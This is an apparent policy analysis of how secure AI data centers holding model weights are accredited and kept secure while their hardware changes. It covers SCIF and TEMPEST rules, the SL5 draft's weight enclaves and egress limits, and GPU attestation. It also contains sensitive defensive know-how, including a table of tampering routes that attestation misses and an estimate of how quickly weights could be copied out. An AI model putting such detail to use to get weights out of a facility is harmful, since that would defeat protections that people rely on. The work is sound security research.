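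Livermore itself finds gradual change difficult. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Future Generation High Performance Computing Center (FG-HPCC)* (2025), a June request for ideas from industry, explains that supercomputing centers mostly buy entire integrated systems and run them separately, and that upgrading one part often means changing unrelated parts too. By about 2030, the laboratory wants to buy computing, storage and networks separately, accept each on its own, and add or remove them without disturbing users. The country's most experienced operators of classified supercomputers are therefore still working toward the piecemeal upgrades that AI companies already make.

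Livermore blames its trouble with upgrades on how it buys hardware, not on the approval of the room. It does complain that rigid network security zones limit the work each piece of hardware can do. It expects to keep classified and unclassified systems physically separate, but within each it wants software and encryption to separate users. Staff could then reassign hardware from one group to another without recabling it. If officials accept that arrangement, some reconfigurations would no longer be physical changes.

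The laboratories' record shows that they can install a completely new machine in a classified hall every several years. Replacing failed parts must also be routine, since a machine with tens of thousands of accelerators would soon stop working otherwise. There is much less evidence about enlarging or recabling a classified machine while it is in use, which is where AI clusters differ most from the laboratories' machines.

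Others are making the same comparison. The agenda for NIST's July workshop on AI data center security (NIST 2026) lists a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", on how security patterns differ between supercomputing and AI. Wofford's conclusions don't seem to be public. Staff from the Defense Department's supercomputing program were due to help chair the sessions on facilities and standards, so the government presumably considers their experience relevant.

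The Mission supercomputer at Los Alamos may soon provide a better test. Its first part, Starlight, is due in late 2026 and uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). The rest of Mission is due in 2027 and 2028. If Starlight starts classified work before the other parts arrive, Los Alamos will have to expand a classified AI machine while people are using it.

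## The case for a new standard and for protection inside the chip

Supporters of the third view think that AI companies will always change their clusters more often, and in smaller steps, than a weapons laboratory does. They want rules written for AI data centers. They also want chips that protect the model weights by themselves, so that security depends less on who recables the racks.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models, and found that the standards were not designed for such a facility. Ordinary data centers inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, where there is nowhere to put an inspection device. Outside classified work, the standards also rarely require enough protection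 against emanations. Operators therefore either treat an AI cluster like any other data center or make up their own controls.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, likewise found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. That finding may be slightly out of date. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has issued security requirements for AI computing platforms, though "platform" here means computing, storage, networks and software, not the building.

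Both complaints are about what the standards protect, not how the standards handle new hardware. A new standard could therefore fix every gap on the list and still make it slow to add a rack.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The most detailed proposal is the SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an "overlay", a document that adds to an existing standard, in this case NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security controls. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

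All hardware on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, a space with radio shielding, filtered power, no wireless devices, and unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. Any new pipe or power feed must leave that enclosure intact, so the building work for a new generation of hardware would be about as hard as in a SCIF. The draft also describes Black Zones, which have no network path to anything protected. The draft doesn't suggest it, but an operator could assemble and test new racks in a Black Zone, much as Livermore first ran El Capitan on an unclassified network.

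Inside the Red Zone, the systems that can read the model weights are in a "weight enclave". Only approved and cryptographically signed code runs there, and a hardware device limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are large and most outputs are small. Copying out one terabyte of weights takes about 93 days at one megabit per second, but only a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, and they note that the method fails if legitimate outputs are about as large as the weights.

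The limit makes hardware changes easier in one respect, because it holds however staff rearrange the racks behind it, but it makes growth harder. Each enclave must stay in a single facility, enclaves at different facilities can't connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. An operator who runs out of power at one site therefore couldn't simply add racks at another. Companies are moving in the opposite direction. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so they can train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rule.

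Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Unlike shielding in the walls, this shielding moves with the rack, so operators would have less reason to worry about which machine is closest to the outside wall when they rearrange a hall. A TEMPEST specialist might even accept a single test of an enclosure design as covering every rack that uses it.

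A rack that draws 100 kilowatts needs coolant pipes, thick power cables and a great deal of fiber, all of which must pass through the shielded enclosure, and each opening is a possible leak. Opening the enclosure to replace a tray breaks the shielding until the door is closed. The next generation of racks may also not fit inside. The Task Force hasn't decided whether the full 100 decibels of shielding is necessary, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so ordering several hundred enclosures before it decides is risky.

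The chips in an enclave must encrypt everything they send to each other, including over the short copper links inside a rack. If they do, someone who taps a cable gets only scrambled data, and moving a cable from one switch to another exposes much less than it would today.

Once a cable leaves the Red Zone, though, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter than the SCIF rules, because it requires a protected distribution system even for encrypted enclave traffic. Network links between facilities need two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. If the operator wants a faster link, both devices have to support the higher speed. Each must also stop all traffic if it fails, and the Task Force hasn't settled how to provide spares.

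An operator who followed the draft would need protection in the chip as well as in the room, and would have more to check when a new rack arrives than the operator of an ordinary SCIF.

### Whether the draft covers hardware changes

Rules about new racks would be expected under configuration management, which usually means controlling changes to a system. The configuration management section of the SL5 draft contains a single control, which requires a list of approved software and blocks all other software. It does not cover a technician replacing a tray.

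Two controls elsewhere do affect hardware. One requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and the other requires them to inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterward. Both are meant to catch bad parts, but neither specifies who approves a change, how long the decision may take, which records staff must update, or how much a Red Zone can change before it needs a new certification.

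A company still couldn't change its hardware freely. The draft is partial, and Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to also follow most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The NIST catalog already has controls for approving changes, analyzing their effect on security and keeping an inventory of parts. Hardware changes at an SL5 site would therefore be subject to the ordinary rules that critics consider a poor fit for AI clusters.

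The Task Force wants "both strong security and operational effectiveness", and it may address hardware changes in a later version. According to NIST's agenda, Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, was due to present AI705, an overlay on ICD 705, at the agency's July workshop. Its title refers to secure work areas and protection against emanations. The text doesn't seem to be public, so it is unclear whether AI705 would let an operator add a rack without a new approval.

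### NIST, CAISI and RAND

The government's effort is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson published their draft, NIST SP 800-239, in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. They analyze threats to an AI data center's "computing environment", which they divide into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The subjects that matter most to an accrediting official are outside the draft's scope. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the site perimeter, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a "correlative initiative".

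The draft is useful mainly for its description of the problem. Hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a training run weeks into its progress. Guo and Tomlinson also point out that traditional audits are snapshots, which suit AI poorly because so much changes between them. They were writing mostly about data and models, but the point also applies to racks. They recommend building continuous monitoring and compliance checks into a data center from the start.

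They also recommend, for other reasons, that training software work around failed hardware, for instance by having the remaining machines redo only the lost part of a calculation. This could help with approvals, because the cluster wouldn't need each replacement immediately. The operator could collect a week's failed parts and ask for approval of all the replacements together, though the cluster would run slightly below full capacity in the meantime.

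SP 800-239 wouldn't bind a classified cluster in any case. NIST guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve their use, and private companies follow them voluntarily.

The companion effort apparently hasn't produced a public document yet. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the page announcing the July workshop, lists construction, power, the supply chain, and physical and personnel security among the topics. It describes the event partly as a way to hear what people need. Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to present an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" there and to chair the session on construction and physical security. The framework may well be the companion effort, or the start of it.

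CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). The name probably changed because of a September 29 executive order, described in Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The October document gives voluntary advice on AI agents that act without authorization, so it isn't the missing framework.

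RAND is working on a standard for level 3 of its five-level scale. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present it at the same workshop, and again there seems to be no public text. A level 3 standard would probably have less demanding requirements for the building than SL5 does, which would make it easier to keep meeting when hardware changes. It would also reach more companies sooner.

### How a replacement part could identify itself

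The hardware half of the argument depends on attestation, a way for a chip to give cryptographic evidence of what it is and what firmware it is running. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device.) For a replacement GPU, it would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, for example by permanently blowing tiny fuses, and keeps a record that lets others recognize the key's signature.
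2. When a technician installs the chip and turns it on, a protected part of it measures each piece of firmware, producing a short fingerprint of the code.
3. A checking server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its secret key. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
4. The server confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match approved firmware. It can also compare the chip's identity with the delivery records.
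5. Only then does the chip receive the keys it needs to join the encrypted links, and after that the model weights.

The exchange could take seconds, and staff could repeat it as often as they liked. Thiergart and colleagues want it to run continuously and keep a log that reveals any tampering. They also want accelerators to check each other directly before exchanging data, without relying on the ordinary processor beside them. An accrediting official could use the log to see which chips were in the hall yesterday, which a checklist could not show.

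Firmware is a good target for this kind of check. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive when staff wipe a machine or replace its disks. They single out the small management processor on each server's main board, which can change startup settings and install new firmware remotely. A replacement board comes with its own management processor, so attesting the GPU alone wouldn't be enough.

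Attestation also has limits that no improvement in the cryptography will remove:

| Problem with the replacement part | Would attestation catch it? |
|---|---|
| Counterfeit chip with no valid key | Yes |
| Genuine chip with altered firmware | Yes, if the measuring part still works |
| Genuine chip with a transmitter hidden on its circuit board | No |
| Genuine chip with a flaw added at the factory | Probably not |
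| Fake chip using a key stolen from a genuine one | No, unless someone has reported the theft |

Attestation can replace only part of an inspection, because it cannot detect a cable that a technician left hanging through a wall or a new rack's radio emissions. Somebody still has to inspect the cabling and measure the emissions.

### Why today's chips fall short

Chips available today don't do everything the argument requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the ordinary processor to keep the GPU's memory private and to verify its code. The GPU doesn't control those protections, so if someone replaces or compromises the ordinary processor, the GPU's guarantees are in doubt too. Replacing one part would mean also checking the parts connected to it.

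A larger problem is that the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia's design makes sense for cloud customers, who mostly want protection from a snooping administrator or another customer's software. But an SL5 attacker may have bribed a technician or had access to the rack overnight in a warehouse. If the vendor never claimed that the chip could resist someone with probes and plenty of time, a valid signature from it is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The operator then has to rely on walls, guards and inspections, which the hardware was supposed to make less important.

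Even if an accelerator runs only approved code, an attacker can combine several permitted operations into a sequence that sends out secrets, and today's accelerators have no way to prevent this. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware also checks the order of tasks, and which doesn't depend on the server's CPU being secure. Another is to run only large, pre-combined blocks of code that have been verified. Operators could do this without the vendor's help, but it would mean more work for their engineers. It is not yet clear whether either method can handle normal training and research.

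Fixing the chips will be slow. Manufacturers must include the security features before they finalize a design, and Thiergart and colleagues expect the features to take years to develop. They also list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI hardware has few suppliers, which gives buyers little leverage. Nvidia and others may have closed some of the gaps in chips newer than Blackwell, but operators can't count on such fixes for the racks they are installing now.

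Even if chips with built-in protection arrive, each new generation will change the protection, and someone will have to evaluate it again. A wall, by contrast, protects any machine behind it, including one designed after the wall was built. With a new generation of chips every year, the repeated evaluations could be a heavy burden. But one evaluation could serve every facility that uses the chip, whereas an accrediting official's approval of one room doesn't cover the room next door. That would favor large operators with thousands of identical racks, though a facility that wanted the newest chip in its first month would still have to wait for the evaluation.

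### Approving changes in advance

Better chips would produce evidence faster, but that doesn't help if each change still has to wait for a person to read the evidence. Suppose a hall has one hardware failure an hour, the high end of what Guo and Tomlinson describe, and every replacement goes to a board that takes 10 days to decide. About 240 requests would be waiting at any time, or about 10 if the hall had one failure a day. A sensible operator wouldn't send routine replacements to such a board, and the Air Force already exempts emergency repairs from its process at Scott.

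The more general solution is continuous authorization. The official approves the operator's method of making and checking changes, then monitors evidence that the operator is following it. The official usually also approves certain classes of change in advance. The operator can make and record changes in those classes without asking permission, but needs permission for any other change.

FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, introduced a version of this in 2025. Previously, providers generally needed approval before making a significant change. Under the new rules, they don't have to give formal notice of routine, recurring changes. They must report "adaptive" changes, which adjust an existing service, within ten business days of finishing them. They must give at least 30 business days' notice before "transformative" changes, which alter the service's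 risks more deeply. Moving a service to a more sensitive category of data still requires a new assessment.

The Defense Department set out its conditions for continuous authorization in a 2022 memo. A system's operators must monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend it against attacks, and produce software through an approved secure process. In September 2025 the department announced a broader overhaul of how it manages cyber risk, with more automation and fewer periodic checks.

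The results so far provide little evidence about racks. FedRAMP has reported much faster approvals of new cloud services since its reforms began, but neither program seems to have published how long hardware changes take under the new rules, or whether security failures became more common. Judging by its third condition, the Defense Department's version suits software teams that constantly release new code.

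More importantly, both reforms concern the authorization to operate, not the accreditation of the room. A cloud provider could be completely free to add servers under FedRAMP and still need an accrediting official's agreement to run a pipe through a SCIF wall. Nobody appears to have tried continuous accreditation of a physical space.

For an AI hall, the official could approve in advance any replacement that is the same model, goes in the same slot, runs approved firmware and passes attestation. The operator could add racks of a model already in the hall to positions with tested power, cooling and shielding, and notify the official afterward. A new model, a new cable out of the room or any work on the walls would still need a decision first. The official would then spend time on a few large changes each year instead of hundreds of small ones. Much of this could start without better chips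 if staff checked serial numbers and firmware by other means.

### Making changes rare instead

Some researchers at RAND would instead design a data center that hardly changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that only run finished models, with a minimum of purpose-built features, fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND considers these facilities buildable now with proven technology.

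Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". They favor a custom design with no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what comes in. Such a facility would be much easier to keep accredited, because its documents would stay accurate for longer.

A fixed facility would be a poor place to train a frontier model or do research, because people doing that work keep trying new software and adding capacity. RAND accepts that the restrictions limit general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could run its most sensitive finished model in a fixed facility and train models in one that changes. But the facility used for training would also hold model weights, so it would need protection at least as good as the fixed facility's.

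### Who should sign the approval

The draft avoids waiting for slow government officials by having the company's own security officer certify the Red Zone. That officer could presumably approve changes to it the same afternoon. The obvious objection is that the officer works for the company that wants the rack switched on and, unlike a government official, would have to explain to its chief executive why $1 billion of hardware is sitting idle.

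A government accrediting official also can't grant waivers. The SL5 draft has no waiver process and doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the decision. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Approving changes in advance has a related weakness. A hundred small changes can each fit an approved class but together produce a hall that nobody would have approved as a whole, with more heat, more cables and different emissions. This resembles the attack in which several permitted operations add up to a leak. Automation could make the weakness worse, since a wrong entry on the list of approved firmware would let in every affected part at once, without anyone checking them individually.

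Supporters can reply that without a new standard, most AI companies would probably have no accreditation, because they have no sponsor for their training clusters. Frequent automatic checks might also catch a bad part that an official who visits every five years would miss.

That reply is convincing about the need for a standard, but less so about letting the company judge itself. RAND has outlined four models: a government-enforced standard for high-risk developers, a government program that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with the government sharing intelligence and technical expertise. Under any of the first three, an outside body could approve the classes of change, limit how much a hall may change before a new inspection, and audit the attestation logs without warning. The company's own officer would approve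 individual changes within those limits.

This arrangement would keep most of the speed, because the outside body wouldn't have to act before each rack goes live. It would also give the security officer a rule to point to when someone senior wants an exception. The outside body would need people who understand both AI hardware and physical security, and the government already seems short of them. It would also need the power to shut down a hall that broke the rules. A company might accept that power in the hands of a regulator or a large federal customer, but probably not a consortium of its competitors.

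## Which hardware changes reopen an approval

The public rules for SCIFs don't list which hardware changes need a new approval. A security officer deciding how to handle a new rack has to work from a few broad phrases and two checklists. On a plain reading, the operator needs advance permission to work on the walls or to run unencrypted cables to another building. For most changes to the computers, the SCIF rules seem to require only accurate records, though the computer system is approved separately.

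### Reporting a change

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec requires the security officer to report immediately any change "affecting the security posture of the SCIF", along with any steps taken to correct or mitigate it. It doesn't define security posture. The next paragraph lets the accrediting official suspend or revoke the accreditation if conditions are unsatisfactory, so the requirement is probably aimed more at broken alarms and damaged doors than at planned upgrades. One security officer could reasonably decide that a new rack isn't reportable if it works as intended, while a more cautious one might report every rack.

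Read literally, the rule requires operators to report a change but not to get permission first, so an operator could install a rack in the morning and report it in the afternoon. Few operators would risk that with an expensive cluster. If the official found the conditions unsatisfactory and suspended the accreditation, the SCIF would have to close until the operator fixed them, and staff would have to move all the intelligence material to another SCIF. That is feasible for a few safes full of paper, but the owner of a cluster may have no other SCIF with enough storage.

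Some changes clearly affect security even though they don't touch the walls. A new row of tall racks could block a motion sensor's view of the floor. A cooling or power unit might have a wireless link for setup. Before wireless technology enters a SCIF, the accrediting official, the certified TEMPEST technical authority and whoever approves the IT systems must all approve it. That rule is in a passage on unclassified networks, but it would probably cover a wireless cooling unit, which could therefore need more approvals than the GPUs it serves.

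The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also requires the security officer to revise the operating procedures when any aspect of security changes, and to send every revision to the accrediting official for approval. Equipment maintenance is one of the subjects the center suggests for the procedures, so an operator could write down how technicians swap failed parts, get the official to approve that once, and follow it each time. This would come close to the advance approval that supporters of a new standard want, without requiring a new rule. The center doesn't mention using the procedures this way, though, and an official might refuse.

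Changes can also bring forward an inspection. Five years is the maximum interval between official reviews, and the official may come sooner because of the threat, the sensitivity of the programs, past security performance or "facility modifications". The Tech Spec does not specify how large a modification has to be to prompt an early review, or how much sooner the review should happen.

Re-accreditation has a higher threshold. In the 2010 text of ICS 705-2, ODNI requires it after "major modifications" to the SCIF, or changes to the threat or to the sensitivity of the programs inside. An operator could therefore trigger re-accreditation just by moving a more sensitive program onto the same racks. ODNI doesn't define a major modification. It revised the standard in 2016 and 2022, so the threshold may have changed, but the newer text doesn't seem to be public.

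ODNI also keeps an inventory of SCIFs, which agencies must update within 30 days of a change. The inventory covers details such as location, type, review dates and waivers, but not computers, so an operator could replace every rack in a hall without changing the hall's entry.

With wording this loose, whether a change reopens an approval depends a lot on the official. Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman pointed out in November 2024 that there was no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST, according to NISPPAC (2024), the committee that advises the government on contractors' security. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, argues that officials were supposed to use ICD 705 to manage overall risk but now mostly check for compliance. If that is right, an official may care more about whether the hall still matches its paperwork after a new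 rack is installed than about whether the rack makes the hall less safe.

### Computers on the checklists

ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist V1.5* has an "Update/Page Change" box at the top, so ODNI evidently expects operators to correct individual pages without starting a new accreditation. The checklist doesn't specify which changes need a corrected page, or how soon.

The form also requires much more detail about office equipment than about servers. An operator must give the make, model and serial number of every machine that combines printer, copier or fax functions. The only question about classified computers is whether the facility processes classified information electronically. If it does, the operator must fill in a second form.

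The operator would list GPUs on that form, ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*. The operator must mark on a floor plan every piece of equipment that electronically processes unencrypted national security information, and give its manufacturer, model, type and classification level. Large facilities may put the list in a spreadsheet. Encrypting the links between GPUs wouldn't exempt the GPUs, because a GPU normally has to decrypt data to work on it.

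The checklist doesn't require serial numbers for this equipment, so every entry is still correct after a technician replaces a failed GPU with another of the same model in the same slot. This is the best textual evidence that a like-for-like swap doesn't reopen the room's approval. An entry does become wrong if a different model is installed or the existing one is moved to a room across the hall.

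Cables are a bigger problem. The operator must supply a diagram showing the location, route and identity of all signal lines within the SCIF, with each one marked as red (carrying unencrypted classified information) or black (carrying encrypted or unclassified information). Unlike the Tech Spec's labeling rules, this requirement covers cables that start and end inside the hall. For a hall with 300 racks of 72 GPUs each, and one fiber link leaving the rack from each GPU, the diagram would need 21,600 lines, plus the links between switches. ODNI presumably wrote the requirement with office floors in mind. An accrediting official might accept a cable database with a simplified drawing, but an operator should ask before the first recabling.

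### Old standards and current ones

Under ICD 705, re-accrediting an older SCIF can cost far more than the change that led to it. ODNI let SCIFs that were already accredited in May 2010 keep operating under the standards of their most recent accreditation. A SCIF that is re-accredited must meet the current standards unless the head of the agency grants a waiver. Each re-accreditation can therefore raise a facility's requirements but seldom lowers them.

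The explicit permission covers only SCIFs accredited by May 26, 2010. Newer SCIFs seem to have the same protection by implication, because ICS 705-2 requires a SCIF to meet current standards only when it is re-accredited.

An operator with an older hall therefore has a reason to leave the walls alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new cooling pipe costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of counting as a major modification, which would require $50 million of new shielding. The expected cost of the pipe rises from $2 million to $12 million, not counting the computing time lost if the hall has to close during the work. A vague rule can in this way discourage a project that the official might well have allowed. The operator may keep the old racks for another year, and the hall then keeps its old shielding too, which is the opposite of what a security standard should achieve.

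Once re-accreditation is certain, it makes sense for the operator to add every pipe, power feed and cable opening the hall might need in the next decade, because it will have to pay for the shielding anyway. A builder could do the same at the start by installing spare openings and sealing them. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants openings in floors and ceilings kept to a minimum, so the builder would have to persuade the official that a few sealed openings are better than repeated drilling.

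Another way to avoid the ratchet is to accredit an extension as a separate SCIF. The new hall would have to meet current standards, while the old one might keep its existing ones. ODNI's checklist allows for adjoining SCIFs, with doors that have deadbolts and alarms on both sides. But the links between the halls would need either encryption or a protected distribution system, and a training cluster sends a lot of traffic over such links. New holes in the shared wall would also modify the old hall.

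A fairly new facility would face few new requirements if it were re-accredited now. The center published new versions of the Tech Spec in 2012, 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, and the 2021 version still applies. A hall that met that version in 2022 would have to meet the same version today, although a different official might interpret it more strictly. That will change when the next version comes out, so an operator who already knows that a hall needs more pipes has a good reason to get them approved before then.

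Even if the hardware never changes, an accreditation for contract work now expires around the contract's expected end. Adamo Security reports that under the 2022 version of ICS 705-2, a SCIF needs a new accreditation letter to keep operating past its expiry date, and the operator must request an extension at least 30 days before that date. It isn't clear from Adamo's summary whether an extension counts as re-accreditation. If it does, an operator with a five-year contract can stay under the old standards for at most five years.

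A sponsor may also demand an upgrade sooner. According to Cushman & Wakefield, individual programs and sponsors increasingly set the timing now that the government has withdrawn the requirement for compliance plans. Nobody seems to have published what it would cost to bring all existing SCIFs up to the current standard. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) published legislation that includes a section on estimating that cost.

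### The reported 2025 shielding rules

The ratchet matters much more if, as Stolley and colleagues reported in October 2025, ODNI tightened ICD 705 earlier that year. They said the update requires stronger radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, along with TEMPEST measures such as power filters, shielded cabling and honeycomb steel panels on all sides. They expected many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild.

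No public official text seems to match this account. The published ICD 705 is a short policy document that doesn't mention shielding, and the 2021 Tech Spec leaves shielding to the TEMPEST specialist. ODNI has a guideline on architectural radio shielding, but it dates from January 2022 and offers best practices.

Other sources suggest that the new rules were still on the way. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a marketing document from August, calls the changes "upcoming". According to the minutes from NISPPAC (2026), an industry representative in March 2026 expected a new ICS 705-1, the standard for physical and technical security, to come out in the first quarter. Cushman & Wakefield were still waiting for a revision after the May 2026 memo.

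Stolley and colleagues also wrote that contractors had to produce compliance plans by the end of 2025. The government did impose that requirement but later withdrew it. Stolley and colleagues may have combined it with a draft of the new technical rules. Until an official text appears, the shielding requirements are best treated as the law firm's account of how the standard will change. They still matter to an operator planning a hall today, because shielding costs much more to add later.

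In July 2023 the Navy began requiring approved shielding material in all future SCIFs, and in existing ones when they are renovated, according to Adamo Security. The rule applies only to Navy SCIFs and those that support Navy missions. For an AI hall in that group, a modest renovation might be enough to require shielding, which makes the $50 million pipe in the example above less far-fetched.

### Emanations, computer systems and outside cables

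Inside the United States, a SCIF doesn't automatically need shielding. Under the Tech Spec, the TEMPEST specialist orders it when a SCIF processes information electronically and its signals are too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space". The inspectable space is roughly the area around the facility where the operator could find and remove someone with a receiver. ODNI asks for the distance from the SCIF to that edge, and for the location of any areas within 100 meters that foreign nationals or companies control.

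A large campus helps because signals weaken with distance. In open air, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 200 meters away gets a hundredth of the power it would get at 20 meters. Moving a rack from 60 meters to 30 meters from the fence therefore quadruples the power that reaches the fence. Real buildings complicate this, but a rack's position can matter even when its model doesn't change. Moving the fence inward, perhaps because the company sells some land, also increases the power that reaches it from every rack.

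The specialist has to review plans only for construction and renovation, so the rules, read literally, let an operator put a new GPU model into an existing rack without asking anyone. But the evaluation on file was for the old model, and the new one may run at different frequencies and draw much more power. A careful security officer would send the specialist the updated checklist and ask whether the old conclusion still holds. If many operators did this for every new model, they would add to the workload of the specialists, and Andrews already doubted the government could find enough of them.

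Changes inside a rack are more likely to fall under the authorization to operate. NIST's guide to authorizing systems, SP 800-37, lists changes that may be significant enough to need a new authorization decision, including new or upgraded hardware platforms, new operating systems, and changes to network ports or encryption. These count only if they are likely to affect security, so this rule also leaves room for judgment. Replacing a GPU with one of the same model running the same firmware should be routine. A new model usually needs new drivers and firmware, which makes it much harder to argue that nothing significant has changed.

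The consequences of reopening an approval can be fairly mild if the system holds ordinary classified information. According to NISPPAC minutes, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency takes an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a contractor's system. Systems for sensitive compartmented information appear to take considerably longer.

Dividing the hardware differently can also require an approval. If an operator sets aside some racks for a compartmented program, which only certain cleared people may know about, the accrediting official must approve the new area and the program's manager must agree. If another intelligence agency wants to put its own system in the hall, the two agencies need a co-use agreement, and the information security staff must coordinate the installation. Neither rule depends on whether the racks are new, so reassigning old racks to a different customer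 could require more paperwork than replacing them.

Whether a change to cables that run to other buildings reopens an approval depends on encryption and on the material. Unencrypted links need a protected distribution system that complies with CNSSI 7003, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires agencies to comply with the committee's directives and standards for national security systems.

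The Tech Spec doesn't cover changes to a protected system that the accrediting official has already approved. Moving the conduit or extending it to a third building would presumably need a new approval, since the official approved a particular route, but pulling another fiber through the same conduit might not. CNSSI 7003 is the place to look for detailed rules. An operator who expects to add fibers should ask for approval of the conduit at its full capacity.

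Fiber also makes the TEMPEST checklist easier to complete, which is a good reason to use it for new links. An operator whose outgoing signal lines are all fiber can skip the remaining questions about those lines. For copper, ODNI asks about filters and isolation devices, and an operator without them must describe where each line goes, what it connects to and what it is made of.

### Six common changes

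The table applies these rules to a SCIF in the United States. The third column gives the published requirement, and the last column is an inference about what a sensible operator would do. An accrediting official could demand more.

| Change | Approval touched | Published requirement | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical GPU swap | Usually none | ODNI's TEMPEST checklist asks for make, model and place, but not serial number | Log the swap and confirm that the firmware matches |
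| New GPU model in an old rack | TEMPEST review; authorization to operate | The TEMPEST checklist asks for the model; NIST says a new hardware platform may be a significant change | Update the checklist, consult the TEMPEST specialist and send the change to the authorizing official |
| Recabling within the hall | Room's records; sometimes authorization to operate | The TEMPEST checklist asks for a diagram of all signal lines | Update the diagram; seek approval if the change connects separate networks |
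| New link to another building | Protected distribution system if unencrypted; authorization to operate; accreditation if the wall needs a new opening | The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires an approved protected system for unencrypted links between SCIFs | Get approval before using the link; encrypted fiber through an existing opening may need only the system's approval and new drawings |
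| New cooling pipe or power feed through the wall | Accreditation; TEMPEST review | The center treats openings for pipes and conduit as part of the perimeter, and the TEMPEST specialist reviews renovation plans | Get the plans approved before work starts, then expect an inspection and possibly re-accreditation |
| Added floor space | Accreditation; TEMPEST review; authorization to operate for the new machines | ODNI requires re-accreditation for major modifications | Expect a full construction project and re-accreditation under current standards |

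The identical swap is the safest entry in the table, but the replacement may not match the original exactly. Manufacturers sometimes change a circuit board or a supplier without changing the model name, and neither checklist would show it. The replacement may also arrive with newer firmware than the approved version. An operator could reduce both problems by buying spares with the original order and updating them on the same schedule as the installed parts. The failed GPU is also a security risk because it may still hold data when it leaves the hall.

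Adding a rack of a model already in the hall falls between the first two rows of the table. The TEMPEST specialist has seen the model, but the new rack needs a place on the floor plan and adds to the hall's heat, power use and emissions. Adding one rack to 300 is unlikely to matter, but adding a hundred might.

Recabling is the hardest hardware change to classify. Moving a fiber between two switches on the same network seems trivial, but moving it to a switch on a less protected network could send secrets out of the hall, and the two jobs may look the same to the technician. The room's rules don't distinguish them well, so the distinction has to come mostly from the authorization to operate.

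Added floor space is the clearest example of a change that would reopen an approval. The Fixed Facility Checklist includes the total square footage, and an extension moves the perimeter that the official inspected. An official would almost certainly treat a new outer wall as a major modification.

### Why a refresh can reach the walls

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center defines a SCIF's perimeter to include its walls, floors, ceilings, doors and windows, and the openings for ducts, pipes and conduit. A GPU in the hall is not part of the perimeter, but the opening where its cooling pipe passes through the wall is. The accrediting official can therefore treat two changes very differently even when they look similar to the people who run the computers.

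For a new opening, the operator needs a construction security plan before awarding the contract, and the official must approve both the plan and the final design before work starts. The center also advises talking to the official before ordering materials. Workers must put up barriers between the building site and the part of the SCIF still in use. The TEMPEST specialist must review the plans, because a metal pipe or power cable can carry signals out of the room like an antenna. ODNI asks for a pipe's path, size, material and accessibility, and asks whether it has a non-conductive section to interrupt the signals. DAVIS Construction advises builders to coordinate the mechanical, IT and security trades early on openings, and to leave time to test the shielding and repair it if it fails.

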